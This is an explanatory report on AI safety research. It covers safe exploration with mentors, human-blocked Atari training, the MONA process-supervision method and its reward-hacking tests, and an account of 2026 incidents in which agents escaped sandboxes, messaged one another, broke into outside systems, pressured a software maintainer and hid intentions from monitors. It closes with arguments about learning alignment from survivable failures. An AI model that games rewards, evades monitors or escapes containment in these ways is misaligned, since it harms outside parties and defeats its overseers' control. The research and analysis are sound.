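For example, when one number describes each situation (n = 1), L = 1 and the learner runs for a million steps, the best choice of r is 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms. The learner asks roughly 32,000 random questions and at most about 1,000 more about unfamiliar situations. It makes about 32 mistakes, each of which adds at most 0.001 to the risk of an irreversible error, so the total added risk is at most about 3.2%. The learner could lose up to a million steps of reward to such an error, so the added risk lowers its expected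 reward by at most about 32,000 steps' worth, which is close to the number of random questions.

If n numbers describe each situation, both the questions and the regret grow no faster than roughly

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The exponent is always below 1, so both shrink toward zero as a share of the run as T grows. But the exponent quickly approaches 1 as n increases, because the number of questions needed to cover the space is about (1/r)^n. Halving r doubles that number when n is 1 and multiplies it by 1,024 when n is 10.

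| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Exponent | Limit on questions in a million steps | Steps needed before the limit falls to 1% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 10^8 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 10^12 |
| 5 | 11/12 | 320,000 | 10^24 |
| 10 | 21/22 | 530,000 | 10^44 |

With ten dimensions, the learner might ask for help on more than half of its first million steps and still have an added risk of about 53%. That makes the guarantee almost worthless in practice, and a camera image has thousands of dimensions. These figures are upper limits, so a real learner could do much better. Plaut and colleagues expect that a set of recorded examples at the start would help a lot, because the learner wouldn't have to cover the whole space with questions.

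They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Some of its calculations take a great deal of computation, and it has to measure distances perfectly, which amounts to always recognising an unfamiliar situation. That is a major unsolved problem. Earlier sections described speech recognisers that assign high confidence to wrong answers and models that behave differently when they think nobody is testing them. Neither would reliably ask for help at the right moment.

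The guarantee also depends on the mentor. The learner does about as well as the mentor, so if the mentor would make a fatal error, the learner may make it too. For a technology that nobody understands yet, there may be no mentor who knows which actions are fatal.

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which can in principle cope with any computable environment. It defers to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from it. Because it has only a finite amount to learn, it defers less and less, and it eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor. In a test on a 10 × 10 grid with permanent traps, the mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and got more reward than the mentor. It also beat three asymptotically optimal agents, which kept exploring until they fell into traps.

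Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but its other actions may not be. When it isn't exploring, it does whatever it believes is best, and a wrong belief could lead it into a trap. Cohen and colleagues therefore don't claim it is safe overall.

### Human oversight in Atari games

In 2017, before most of these proofs, Saunders and colleagues tried a simple form of human oversight in which the learner didn't have to recognise danger or decide when to ask for help. In Pong, as described earlier, and in two other games, a person blocked dangerous actions and substituted safe ones for about four and a half hours. A neural network called the Blocker, trained on these decisions, then took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

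The results differed between the three games:

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Dying on the first level | Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

The Pong result was fairly robust. The same Blocker also kept other learners from causing any catastrophes, including a learner that the researchers had previously rewarded for causing them.

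Road Runner was harder because the learner could gain by dying. By dying at the right moment, it could repeat part of the first level and collect more points than it would get on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the learner found that it could wait in the top right corner for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker probably missed the danger because the position looked so different from its training examples. The attack emerged from training without anyone designing it, because RL rewarded whatever got past the Blocker.

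Some of the failures came from human error. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels on 20,000 frames, and the new Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20. So even a person who watches every frame isn't the perfect mentor that the proofs assume.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether punishment alone would work by giving a learner a large penalty for each catastrophe without blocking any. In Pong, the penalty was bigger than anything the learner could win in a game, yet the learner never completely stopped causing catastrophes. Once it had mostly stopped making the error, it had few fresh examples of the penalty, and training on other things gradually made it forget what it had learned. Its estimated probability of a forbidden move sometimes rose from one in a billion to 30%. When the researchers turned off learning and had it always choose its most likely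 action, it stopped attempting forbidden moves. This problem differs from Heaven or Hell because the learner had already found out what was dangerous and then forgot it.

The tests were also easy in that the person could prevent every catastrophe at the last moment, for example by moving the paddle up. Many real errors happen long before the damage appears, and to catch them an overseer has to understand the task well enough to judge a whole plan.

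The other obstacle was the amount of human work. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, a learner might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms where it could fall to its death, and a person would need at least a year to watch them. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method wouldn't work for more complex environments without large improvements. They suggested having the person watch only when the learner is near danger or somewhere new, but that again requires a system that never misses an unfamiliar danger.

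More recent methods replace the human overseer with a program. Some researchers now also count the errors made during training, not just those made afterwards. *SafeExplorer*, for example, did this for falls by its simulated walking robots.

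## Judging plans instead of results

A person watching an AI system play Pong can stop a bad move at the last moment, but a design mistake in a chemical plant has to be found before the plant is built. In process supervision, a supervisor rewards an AI system for steps or plans that look good, without waiting for the result. If the supervisor judges each plan before anyone carries it out, the only loss from a bad plan is the time spent reading it.

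Suppose a company wants an AI to design chemical plants. With outcome-based reward, the company would build each design, run it for several years, and reward the AI for high profits and few recorded leaks. The AI would learn to avoid explosions only after some of its plants had exploded. With process supervision, an engineer would read the AI's proposal for a cooling system and score it before anyone ordered the parts.

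Outcome-based reward can also be misleading. An AI rewarded for having few recorded leaks could put the gas sensors where they miss most leaks. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want.

Scoring each step doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose the engineer doesn't notice the trick, but gives the bad sensor layout 0.6 and a good one 0.8 because the bad one looks odd. Later, the plant's safety record scores 0.5 with the good layout and 1 with the bad one. The good layout's total is 1.3 and the bad one's is 1.6, so ordinary RL, which maximises the total, still teaches the AI to put the sensors in the wrong places.

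### How MONA works

Researchers at Google DeepMind designed a training method for this problem. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It has four steps:

1. Developers divide a task into steps that are small enough for a supervisor to judge and too small to do serious damage.
2. The AI takes a step.
3. The supervisor estimates how much the step will help with the rest of the task, without checking what actually happens later. This estimate is the approval.
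4. Training adjusts the AI's choice at that step using only the approval and any reward that the step earns immediately.

If r₁ is the reward for the current step and r₂ to r_T are the later ones, ordinary RL maximises

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T,

while MONA maximises

r₁ + a₁,

where a₁ is the approval. In the sensor example, the AI now compares 0.8 with 0.6 and learns the good layout. The engineer doesn't have to detect the trick. She only has to like the bad layout slightly less than the good one.

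The AI can still learn long plans, because the supervisor approves of steps that will be useful later. But it learns them only when she can see how each step will help.

An AI trained on its supervisor's approval can also become better than her. Suppose her approval of each step equals the reward she would earn, on average, if she took over after it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an AI that maximises immediate reward plus this approval does at least as well as she would in every situation. It can do better because it picks the best available step each time, including steps she wouldn't have thought of. Real supervisors can't estimate this future reward exactly, so the proof shows only what is possible.

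### Three tests

The team compared MONA with ordinary RL on three tasks. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the test cases for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered.

With ordinary RL, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. This model received a lower measured reward overall, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

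In the second task, the model summarised a loan application and then used only the summary to accept or reject it. The researchers invented the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

The model trained with ordinary RL still got nearly every decision right. It described similar finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, then used the tone to decide. The model trained with MONA got about 70% right, the most possible without using nationality. The monitor probably didn't teach the first model to hide the information, since in one experiment the team accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality and the model still hid it in the tone.

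The third task is a simple game on a 4 × 4 grid. A program should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects the box going in. If the program first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both boxes and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original team's data that after ordinary RL, the program cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

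Training with MONA produced less measured reward in these tasks than ordinary RL, but most of the difference came from cheating. The researchers had chosen tasks where this would happen. In a fourth task, two AI bidders could collude in a series of auctions, but they didn't settle on colluding even with ordinary RL, so the test was inconclusive. We therefore don't know how much MONA would reduce useful performance on a task with an accurate reward. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, because developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacking in them.

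Developers can also choose a compromise in which training looks a few steps ahead. In the grid game, this tended to improve performance, especially when the approval was inaccurate. When training looked too far ahead, the cheating came back.

### What can go wrong with approval

The supervisor has to judge the step itself, not its result. In one version of the loan task, the team let an untrained copy of the model make the decision and based the approval on whether that decision was right. The model being trained soon learned to slant its summaries so that nationality would affect the copy's decision without the copy detecting it. A prediction market could fail similarly, because traders who noticed the slant would bet on a correct decision without telling the supervisor why.

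Daniel Filan (2025) discussed this problem with David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, on a podcast. Filan pointed out that a supervisor who understands part of a plan can be worse than one who understands none of it. She might approve a strange business plan because she foresees that it will make money but not that it will do so through fraud. If she foresaw neither, she would have no reason to approve it, and if she foresaw both, she would reject it. Lindner agreed that this could happen but thought the other two cases were more likely.

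MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote a program that contained the expected answer to each test. The team discouraged this by penalising long programs. Similarly, an AI rewarded for getting its proposals approved can get more reward by making them sound better than they are.

People can't score millions of steps, so developers would probably train a model to predict human approval. Heath tried this in the grid game. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, and a program that usually fails has few chances to cheat. Heath trained it for only about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each setting only once. So the experiment doesn't show whether predicted approval would work with proper training.

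### The objection from invention

Steven Byrnes had criticised the same idea in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023). In the version he describes, the AI can think for any length of time without access to the outside world and then proposes a step. The supervisor checks some proposals before anyone carries them out. Byrnes accepts that this would stop training from accidentally rewarding harmful actions in the real world, but doubts that such an AI could achieve much.

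Training teaches this AI to propose whatever will look best to the supervisor, whether or not it helps the project, so progress depends on her judgement. Suppose the AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it tempers its steel at. Even if this is the right question, the supervisor has to recognise that it is better than thousands of similar proposals, and she hasn't been working on the design. To judge it properly, she might have to redo much of the work herself.

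Requests for information are especially hard to judge, because their value depends on what the AI doesn't know. In another of Byrnes's examples, an AI asks to buy a $225 document on laser safety because it is unsure about a rule. The supervisor can't tell whether the AI really is unsure.

Both problems are worse for invention. Inventors often try ideas they can't yet justify, see which ones work, and get better at choosing what to try. Outcome-based reward can train this skill, because it rewards an idea that works even if nobody understands why. An AI trained with approval can still see the results of earlier steps and change its plans. But training never rewards it for being right when its supervisor was wrong, so it may not learn to find things she can't recognise.

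Byrnes assumes in his argument that advanced AI will learn roughly the way a human brain does. He says the argument may not apply to language models.

### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. Byrnes cites this move as an example of what process supervision would miss, and Farquhar and colleagues agree that it would be "difficult, if not impossible" to produce with MONA.

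Filan thinks the move was less mysterious than it is reputed to be. Lee didn't dismiss it when he returned to the board, and the commentators seemed to understand the idea once they saw it. Filan expects that a strong amateur would have scored the move low but that a top professional might have scored it high.

A high score isn't enough, though, if another move scores higher. If the professional gives move 37 a 7 and an ordinary move an 8, MONA will train the program to play the ordinary move. People who watched the game could see that move 37 wasn't a blunder, but they weren't sure it was the best move.

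Filan says some opening moves that Go programs discovered are better examples. They look bad until someone plays out about ten more moves, in a game that typically lasts about 200. A supervisor who could look that far ahead might learn to approve them. Filan suggested training a Go program on approval from another program that plays like a strong amateur, to see how far it could surpass its supervisor. Lindner called this a great proposal. It would be a good test because a Go program's strength is easy to measure.

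In Go, developers don't need to give up outcome-based reward, because losing is harmless and the winner is always clear. In a chemical plant, a design with an excellent safety record that nobody understands could be brilliant, like AlphaGo's move 37, or its sensors could be badly placed and miss hazards. Developers who use MONA give up some brilliant designs to avoid rewarding dangerous ones.

### How a supervisor could recognise more

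One reply to Byrnes is that judging a plan can be easier than making one. Lindner says he often recognises a student's research proposal as a great idea even though he wouldn't have thought of it. He therefore expects feedback from people like him could train an AI to be much better at research than they are.

This reply works best when a supervisor can check the reasoning behind a plan, as in mathematics, programming and engineering that relies on well-tested theory, such as the design of a chemical plant that uses familiar reactions. It is much less convincing for drugs, most of which fail in human trials. Experts can judge whether the plan for a drug is sensible, but not how the drug will affect patients. Plans for running an organisation have a similar problem.

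AI assistants could also help the supervisor. Commenters on *MONA Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a 2025 post by Farquhar, Lindner and Rohin Shah, suggested having AI models argue for and against each step before a judge scores it. Assistants could also check calculations or explain why the bolt supplier's answer matters to the rest of the aeroplane.

This would help most with large programs, aircraft and factories, where people have the necessary knowledge but no single supervisor can keep track of it all. In Go, assistants could play out the next ten moves. Byrnes agrees that AI-assisted checks would reduce the problem but doesn't think they would eliminate it. The assistants can't provide facts nobody has discovered. They could also make the same mistakes as the AI they are judging, or persuade the supervisor to approve a step she doesn't understand.

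Small experiments can supply some missing facts. If the engineer doesn't know whether a new catalyst works, she can approve a test with one gram of it, and both she and the AI can use the result when they consider the next step. This is compatible with MONA as long as training doesn't retroactively reward the AI for a successful result. In the discussion of the post, one of MONA's designers also recommended, at least when an AI is using a computer, letting the supervisor see an action's immediate result before scoring it, to avoid simple mistakes.

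Small experiments are most useful for protein design, laboratory chemistry and handling objects with robots, where tests give results fairly quickly and do little damage when they fail. The supervisor still can't tell which test the AI most needs, but she can approve many of them, which she can't do with drug trials.

A small test may also fail to predict what happens at full size. A tank ten times as wide as a flask of the same shape has a tenth as much surface per litre to lose heat through, so a reaction that is safe in the flask can overheat in the tank. Engineers can calculate this for familiar reactions, but each larger batch of a new one is a real trial in which a failure could do more damage.

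## When training and testing cause real harm

AI developers have less control over how much harm a failed attempt does than chemists, who can decide how large a batch to risk. This is because the harm depends partly on how capable the AI is. A weak system that strays from its task usually fails at whatever it does instead, and nobody outside the company notices, but a more capable one may break into another company's computers.

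This applies mainly to agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. Developers train and test them in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep the agents' actions from affecting anything outside. An attempt costs c + pH on average, where p is the chance of an accident and H is the damage it causes. A good sandbox keeps p very low, but p rises as agents get better at finding security flaws. H rises too, because a more capable agent can do more once it gets out.

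RL can make an agent more prone to accidents, whereas practice normally makes a learner less prone to them. If an agent finds the right answer by leaving the sandbox, it still earns the reward, so training makes it more likely to leave again. It may also leave behind instructions that other agents find, in which case one escape leads to many more.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. To measure their full ability, it ran the tests without some of the safeguards in its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got out of their sandboxes and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data. Most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI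 never planned to release.

The agents were mainly looking for answers to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but believed that the grading program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this, so breaking into Hugging Face didn't raise their scores.

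The behaviour had started during training in May and June, when agents that were supposed to work separately began to leave messages for one another and gained unauthorised internet access. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May. When the activity caused an outage in early July, the people who dealt with it didn't understand how much the agents were communicating. They closed the gaps they knew about and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents were exchanging messages and using the internet again. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the decisive alert on 19 July, eight days after the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

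Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of what went wrong in training is therefore mostly OpenAI's own.

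Some agents found the messages, recognised that the others were attacking real systems and refused to join in. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software from ChatGPT could make its models over 100 times less likely to compromise systems in this test, so customers would have faced much less risk than Hugging Face did. But a developer that always tests with every safeguard on won't find out what a model could do if one of them failed.

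### Two more failures in testing

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents, which the company had reported on 30 July, in which Claude models got into real organisations' computer systems without permission. All three happened during evaluations run by a third party, where someone had left internet access open by mistake, so the models didn't have to break out of anything. The models had been told that they had no internet access, and one fictional target had the same name as a real website.

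Anthropic blames this partly on the set-up and partly on the models. The models may have explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm to solve a test problem. At the end of August, Anthropic still didn't know how much the models had understood about what they were doing.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, had a similar failure in late July. It had given agents internet access on purpose and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions, in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

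These figures are a poor guide to how often each model would misbehave elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and some later agents used accounts and instructions it had left behind. AISI had also set up some tasks incorrectly, which led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the exercise. But agents sometimes went beyond the exercise even when they had everything they needed.

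In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because someone was alert.

AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The exercise became dangerous because newer agents could do more with the same access.

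### What cheating teaches

OpenAI and Anthropic suspect that training rewarded their models for cheating. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind its research model and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and that training had reinforced this behavior. This finding fits what happened in July, but it doesn't show that the model would have behaved well without that reinforcement.

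To test the idea directly, Anthropic trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments (tasks and the software that scores them) in which a model could cheat. The researchers then put the model into simulated versions of the summer's incidents, where it broke out of the simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

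This is stronger evidence about the cause than an investigation after the fact, because the researchers could compare the model with and without the training. However, they deliberately put together the worst environments, and another language model made up the results of every action. The experiment shows that cheating in training can produce this kind of behaviour, but not how much it contributed to the real incidents.

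Anthropic had been trying to remove such environments for months. In February it threw away three days of training on one model after seeing signs of cheating. In April it froze all changes to its environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Some flawed environments still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

### Pauses and restarts

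On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused RL for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. The company now requires automatic monitoring of the written reasoning of any model that uses tools in RL or evaluations and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It expects staff to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

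Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own cybersecurity tests. It also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks while it built a program to detect and block escape attempts. By 31 August most of its RL had resumed, though some environments still needed human review.

On 20 September, a configuration error during training gave an OpenAI research model limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. In that time, teams of its agents tried to break out of the sandboxes and found several ways to reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted on 1 October with live internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

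In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is a much weaker claim than that agents can't reach the internet. In an earlier review, METR and Redwood had found weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws that affected its product safeguards, but as of October the reviewers had not verified this.

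By mid-November, OpenAI's general policy was to train models without live internet access, and it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It had also built a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra but released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

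Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks. The company said the delay was unrelated to any incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September, during its pause, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the documentation should ideally amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

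OpenAI would require the argument earlier, because an agent can now do harm long before anyone deploys it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. OpenAI describes rigorous safety cases as a goal, since each more capable generation of models can behave in unexpected ways.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* divides the technical guidelines into alignment training, containment and monitoring. A developer who followed them would have to support roughly these claims:

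| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training isn't teaching the model to cheat or misbehave | Agents and people have checked the training tasks, scoring penalises attempts to exploit them, and staff track how often the model recognises a test |
| The model can't get out | Saved versions of the model have tried to break out, and staff have attacked every service it can reach |
| Staff would notice misbehaviour and stop it | Live monitoring misses very little, agents can't alter the records, and severe alerts can pause the run automatically |

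The guidelines also say programs that score a model's answers shouldn't be given its written reasoning. Otherwise, training might reward reasoning that looks innocent, which would leave monitors with less evidence of misbehavior.

Several senior people would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for example to train another model.

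Tests alone can't easily support the second claim, because a training run may contain far more attempts than any test. DeepSeek's run had about 5.3 million. Suppose that a developer plans an equally long run with agents, and that 10,000 test attempts to escape have all failed. By the rule of three, the chance of escape could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean

5,300,000 × 3/10,000 ≈ 1,600

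escapes during the run. The developer would need about 16 million failed attempts to bring this limit down to one. The calculation is somewhat too pessimistic, because agents in the tests are trying to escape and most agents in training are not.

If monitoring adds a second layer of protection and stops 99% of escapes in time, the limit of 1,600 falls to 16. But this assumes that monitoring works just as well against agents that are good enough to escape. The weakness that METR and Redwood found could have hidden agents' actions from monitoring, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

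In its sketches of safety cases, Anthropic says a mathematical guarantee that an AI system is safe in the real world is probably infeasible. It hopes instead for a clear argument that people can check, ideally with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

### Objections to the proposal

Evidence from tests may become less reliable as models improve. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

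OpenAI's own results for GPT-6.2 Astra are consistent with this. It showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at keeping its intentions out of the reasoning that monitors read. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that monitoring this reasoning has, or will soon have, little value where it matters most. He accepts that, for now, monitors can catch particular escape attempts if they see a model's actions as well as its reasoning.

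The company that wants to continue a run would also write the case for continuing it and employ the people who could veto it. Outside assessors could reduce this conflict of interest. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers, whether the models have tried to, and whether anyone would detect it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

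Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors, but says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. His criticism matters because OpenAI discovered the full extent of the agents' communication only by reviewing its internal records. An assessor who sees only selected material might miss something similar.

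Competition is another obstacle. A developer that stops a run loses time while its rivals continue, and it may not know whether they apply the same standards. An earlier essay, *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, gives other reasons to doubt that companies would hold themselves to such a standard.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that all developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and said its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It would set the thresholds partly by how accurately a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that this measure is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

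### Problems found and problems that came back

Developers could learn from these errors because OpenAI, Hugging Face and everyone else affected survived them. They learned that agents working on separate tasks would cooperate, that tests needed live monitoring as much as products did, and that they should check that a test has a solution before giving it to an agent. AISI says it hadn't anticipated how severe the behaviour would be, so it might not have made these changes without a failure.

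Response times improved too. OpenAI began to stop the runs nearly eight weeks after one of its teams first saw the unauthorised activity. In September, it stopped training on the day of the incident. But this is only one comparison, and the company was already on high alert.

Fixing one gap often did not stop the behaviour. OpenAI's agents gained internet access in May, regained it in July within days of a repair, and found another way online in September, after the August pause. At Anthropic, cheating kept returning in new forms despite a series of detection tools. The company had already described both alignment problems behind its July incidents in earlier reports on its models.

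OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. That is probably true, but OpenAI had by then improved its monitors using what it knew about the incident, so this is weaker evidence that they would catch an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour.

Fixes can also hide a problem if they only teach a model to avoid getting caught. Anthropic modified its new escape detector for RL to avoid giving models a reason to evade it. It is hard to check whether that worked, because a model that had learned to evade the detector would set off fewer alarms, just as a well-behaved one would.

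## Whether alignment can be learned from survivable failures

AI companies also learn by trial and error, as OpenAI and Anthropic did after the incidents of 2026. Yudkowsky thinks developers will eventually build a system whose failure would kill everyone, and that the failures they survive before then won't teach them enough to prevent that one.

### The first critical try

According to item 3 of *AGI Ruin*, developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try" at running an AI with a dangerous level of intelligence. Yudkowsky defended this claim at length in May 2026, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Together, the two essays make this argument:

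1. At some point, people will run an AI that could kill everyone if it tried.
2. If that AI is misaligned, everyone will die, so nobody can correct the mistake.
3. Developers therefore have to test their methods on weaker systems, where a failure doesn't kill everyone.
4. The methods then have to work the first time on a system that could.
5. The two situations are so different, and people understand AI so poorly, that the methods will probably fail.

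Steps 3 and 4 follow from the first two, so the main disagreement is about step 5. Yudkowsky thinks that with unlimited retries, people would work out how to align a superintelligence within a hundred years. He doesn't claim that developers learn nothing from weak systems, or that developers need a perfect theory before they try anything.

One reason for step 5 is that, as mentioned earlier, an AI may not consider overpowering people until it could succeed. Yudkowsky compares testing a weaker AI to deciding whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten, which even a thief might return.

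*AGI Ruin* also argues that many problems will appear late. One is an AI that looks aligned in order to deceive its developers. If we know nothing about when this problem will appear relative to the others, our best guess is that about half of them will come after it. Developers could try to produce those problems early, in the laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, produce them in a realistic form, and find solutions that still work later.

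The figure of one half is a guess based on ignorance. It also describes what happens after deception appears, and deception may appear well before an AI can kill everyone. Researchers have already seen models behave better when they think someone is testing them, so some of the later problems may also appear while developers can still survive them.

In the discussion under *Irretrievability*, Matthew asked whether the phrase "critical try" adds anything, since extinction is always irreversible. Another participant replied that in a critical try, the attempt is likely to prevent further attempts. If a mission to deflect an asteroid fails and there is time to send another, people face a deadline but not a critical try. A misaligned superintelligence, however, could stop people from building a better one.

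### Three projects that had one chance

Yudkowsky's first historical case is a failed repair of NASA's Viking 1 lander, whose battery began to degrade after six years on Mars. Nobody could go there to fix it, but engineers had designed the lander to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to stop the battery from draining too far. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact.

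Being able to send updates to the Viking 1 lander was useful, but engineers couldn't repair it by hand, so once the update system itself failed, they couldn't fix anything. Plans to correct an AI after switching it on have the same weakness, because they depend on the AI continuing to accept corrections. Viking 1 had at least finished its main job, since NASA had planned for only 90 days on the surface, but an AI could still kill everyone after working well for six years.

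Yudkowsky's example of novelty is Mars Observer, a spacecraft that NASA lost contact with in 1993, 11 months into its flight and three days before it should have entered orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes and exploded when the spacecraft prepared to use its engine. NASA knew the relevant physics, had flown earlier probes and could test equipment in a vacuum chamber, but no chamber on Earth could reproduce 11 months of slow leakage in weightlessness. He thinks that NASA's knowledge got the mission close to success, and that AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood valves.

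His third case, about ruin, is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began to build in 1929 based on the lessons of the First World War. French commanders expected a German army to take at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which they thought would give them time to move troops there. In May 1940 the Germans came through the Ardennes before France could respond effectively, and France fell.

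This case is a reply to the claim that developers will have many small chances to learn. France could lose a soldier or a skirmish and keep fighting, but it couldn't lose the war and start again from 1929. A shoe company's founders can redesign a shoe many times, but they usually get only one chance to make the company succeed before the money runs out.

Some commenters objected to the history. One cited the military historian Bret Devereaux to argue that the Maginot Line did its job of pushing the fighting into Belgium, and that France then lost the decisive battle. This doesn't affect Yudkowsky's main point, because France still got no second attempt. Another commenter made the more important objection that Germany also had only one chance, and it won. So the case shows that a failure can be final, but it is weak evidence of how likely failure is.

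### When developers can't see what went wrong

Developers could also fail to learn from mistakes they survive. John Wentworth, who ran the ball-and-cup workshop, makes this argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. He thinks that if this works for alignment, we will probably survive, so researchers should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't. The best-known cases are a sudden jump in ability and a deceptive AI, but he thinks some more ordinary ones are at least as important.

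In one example, a manager pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some errors, but they also stop the software from reporting others. Customers still run into those errors, but the manager no longer sees them.

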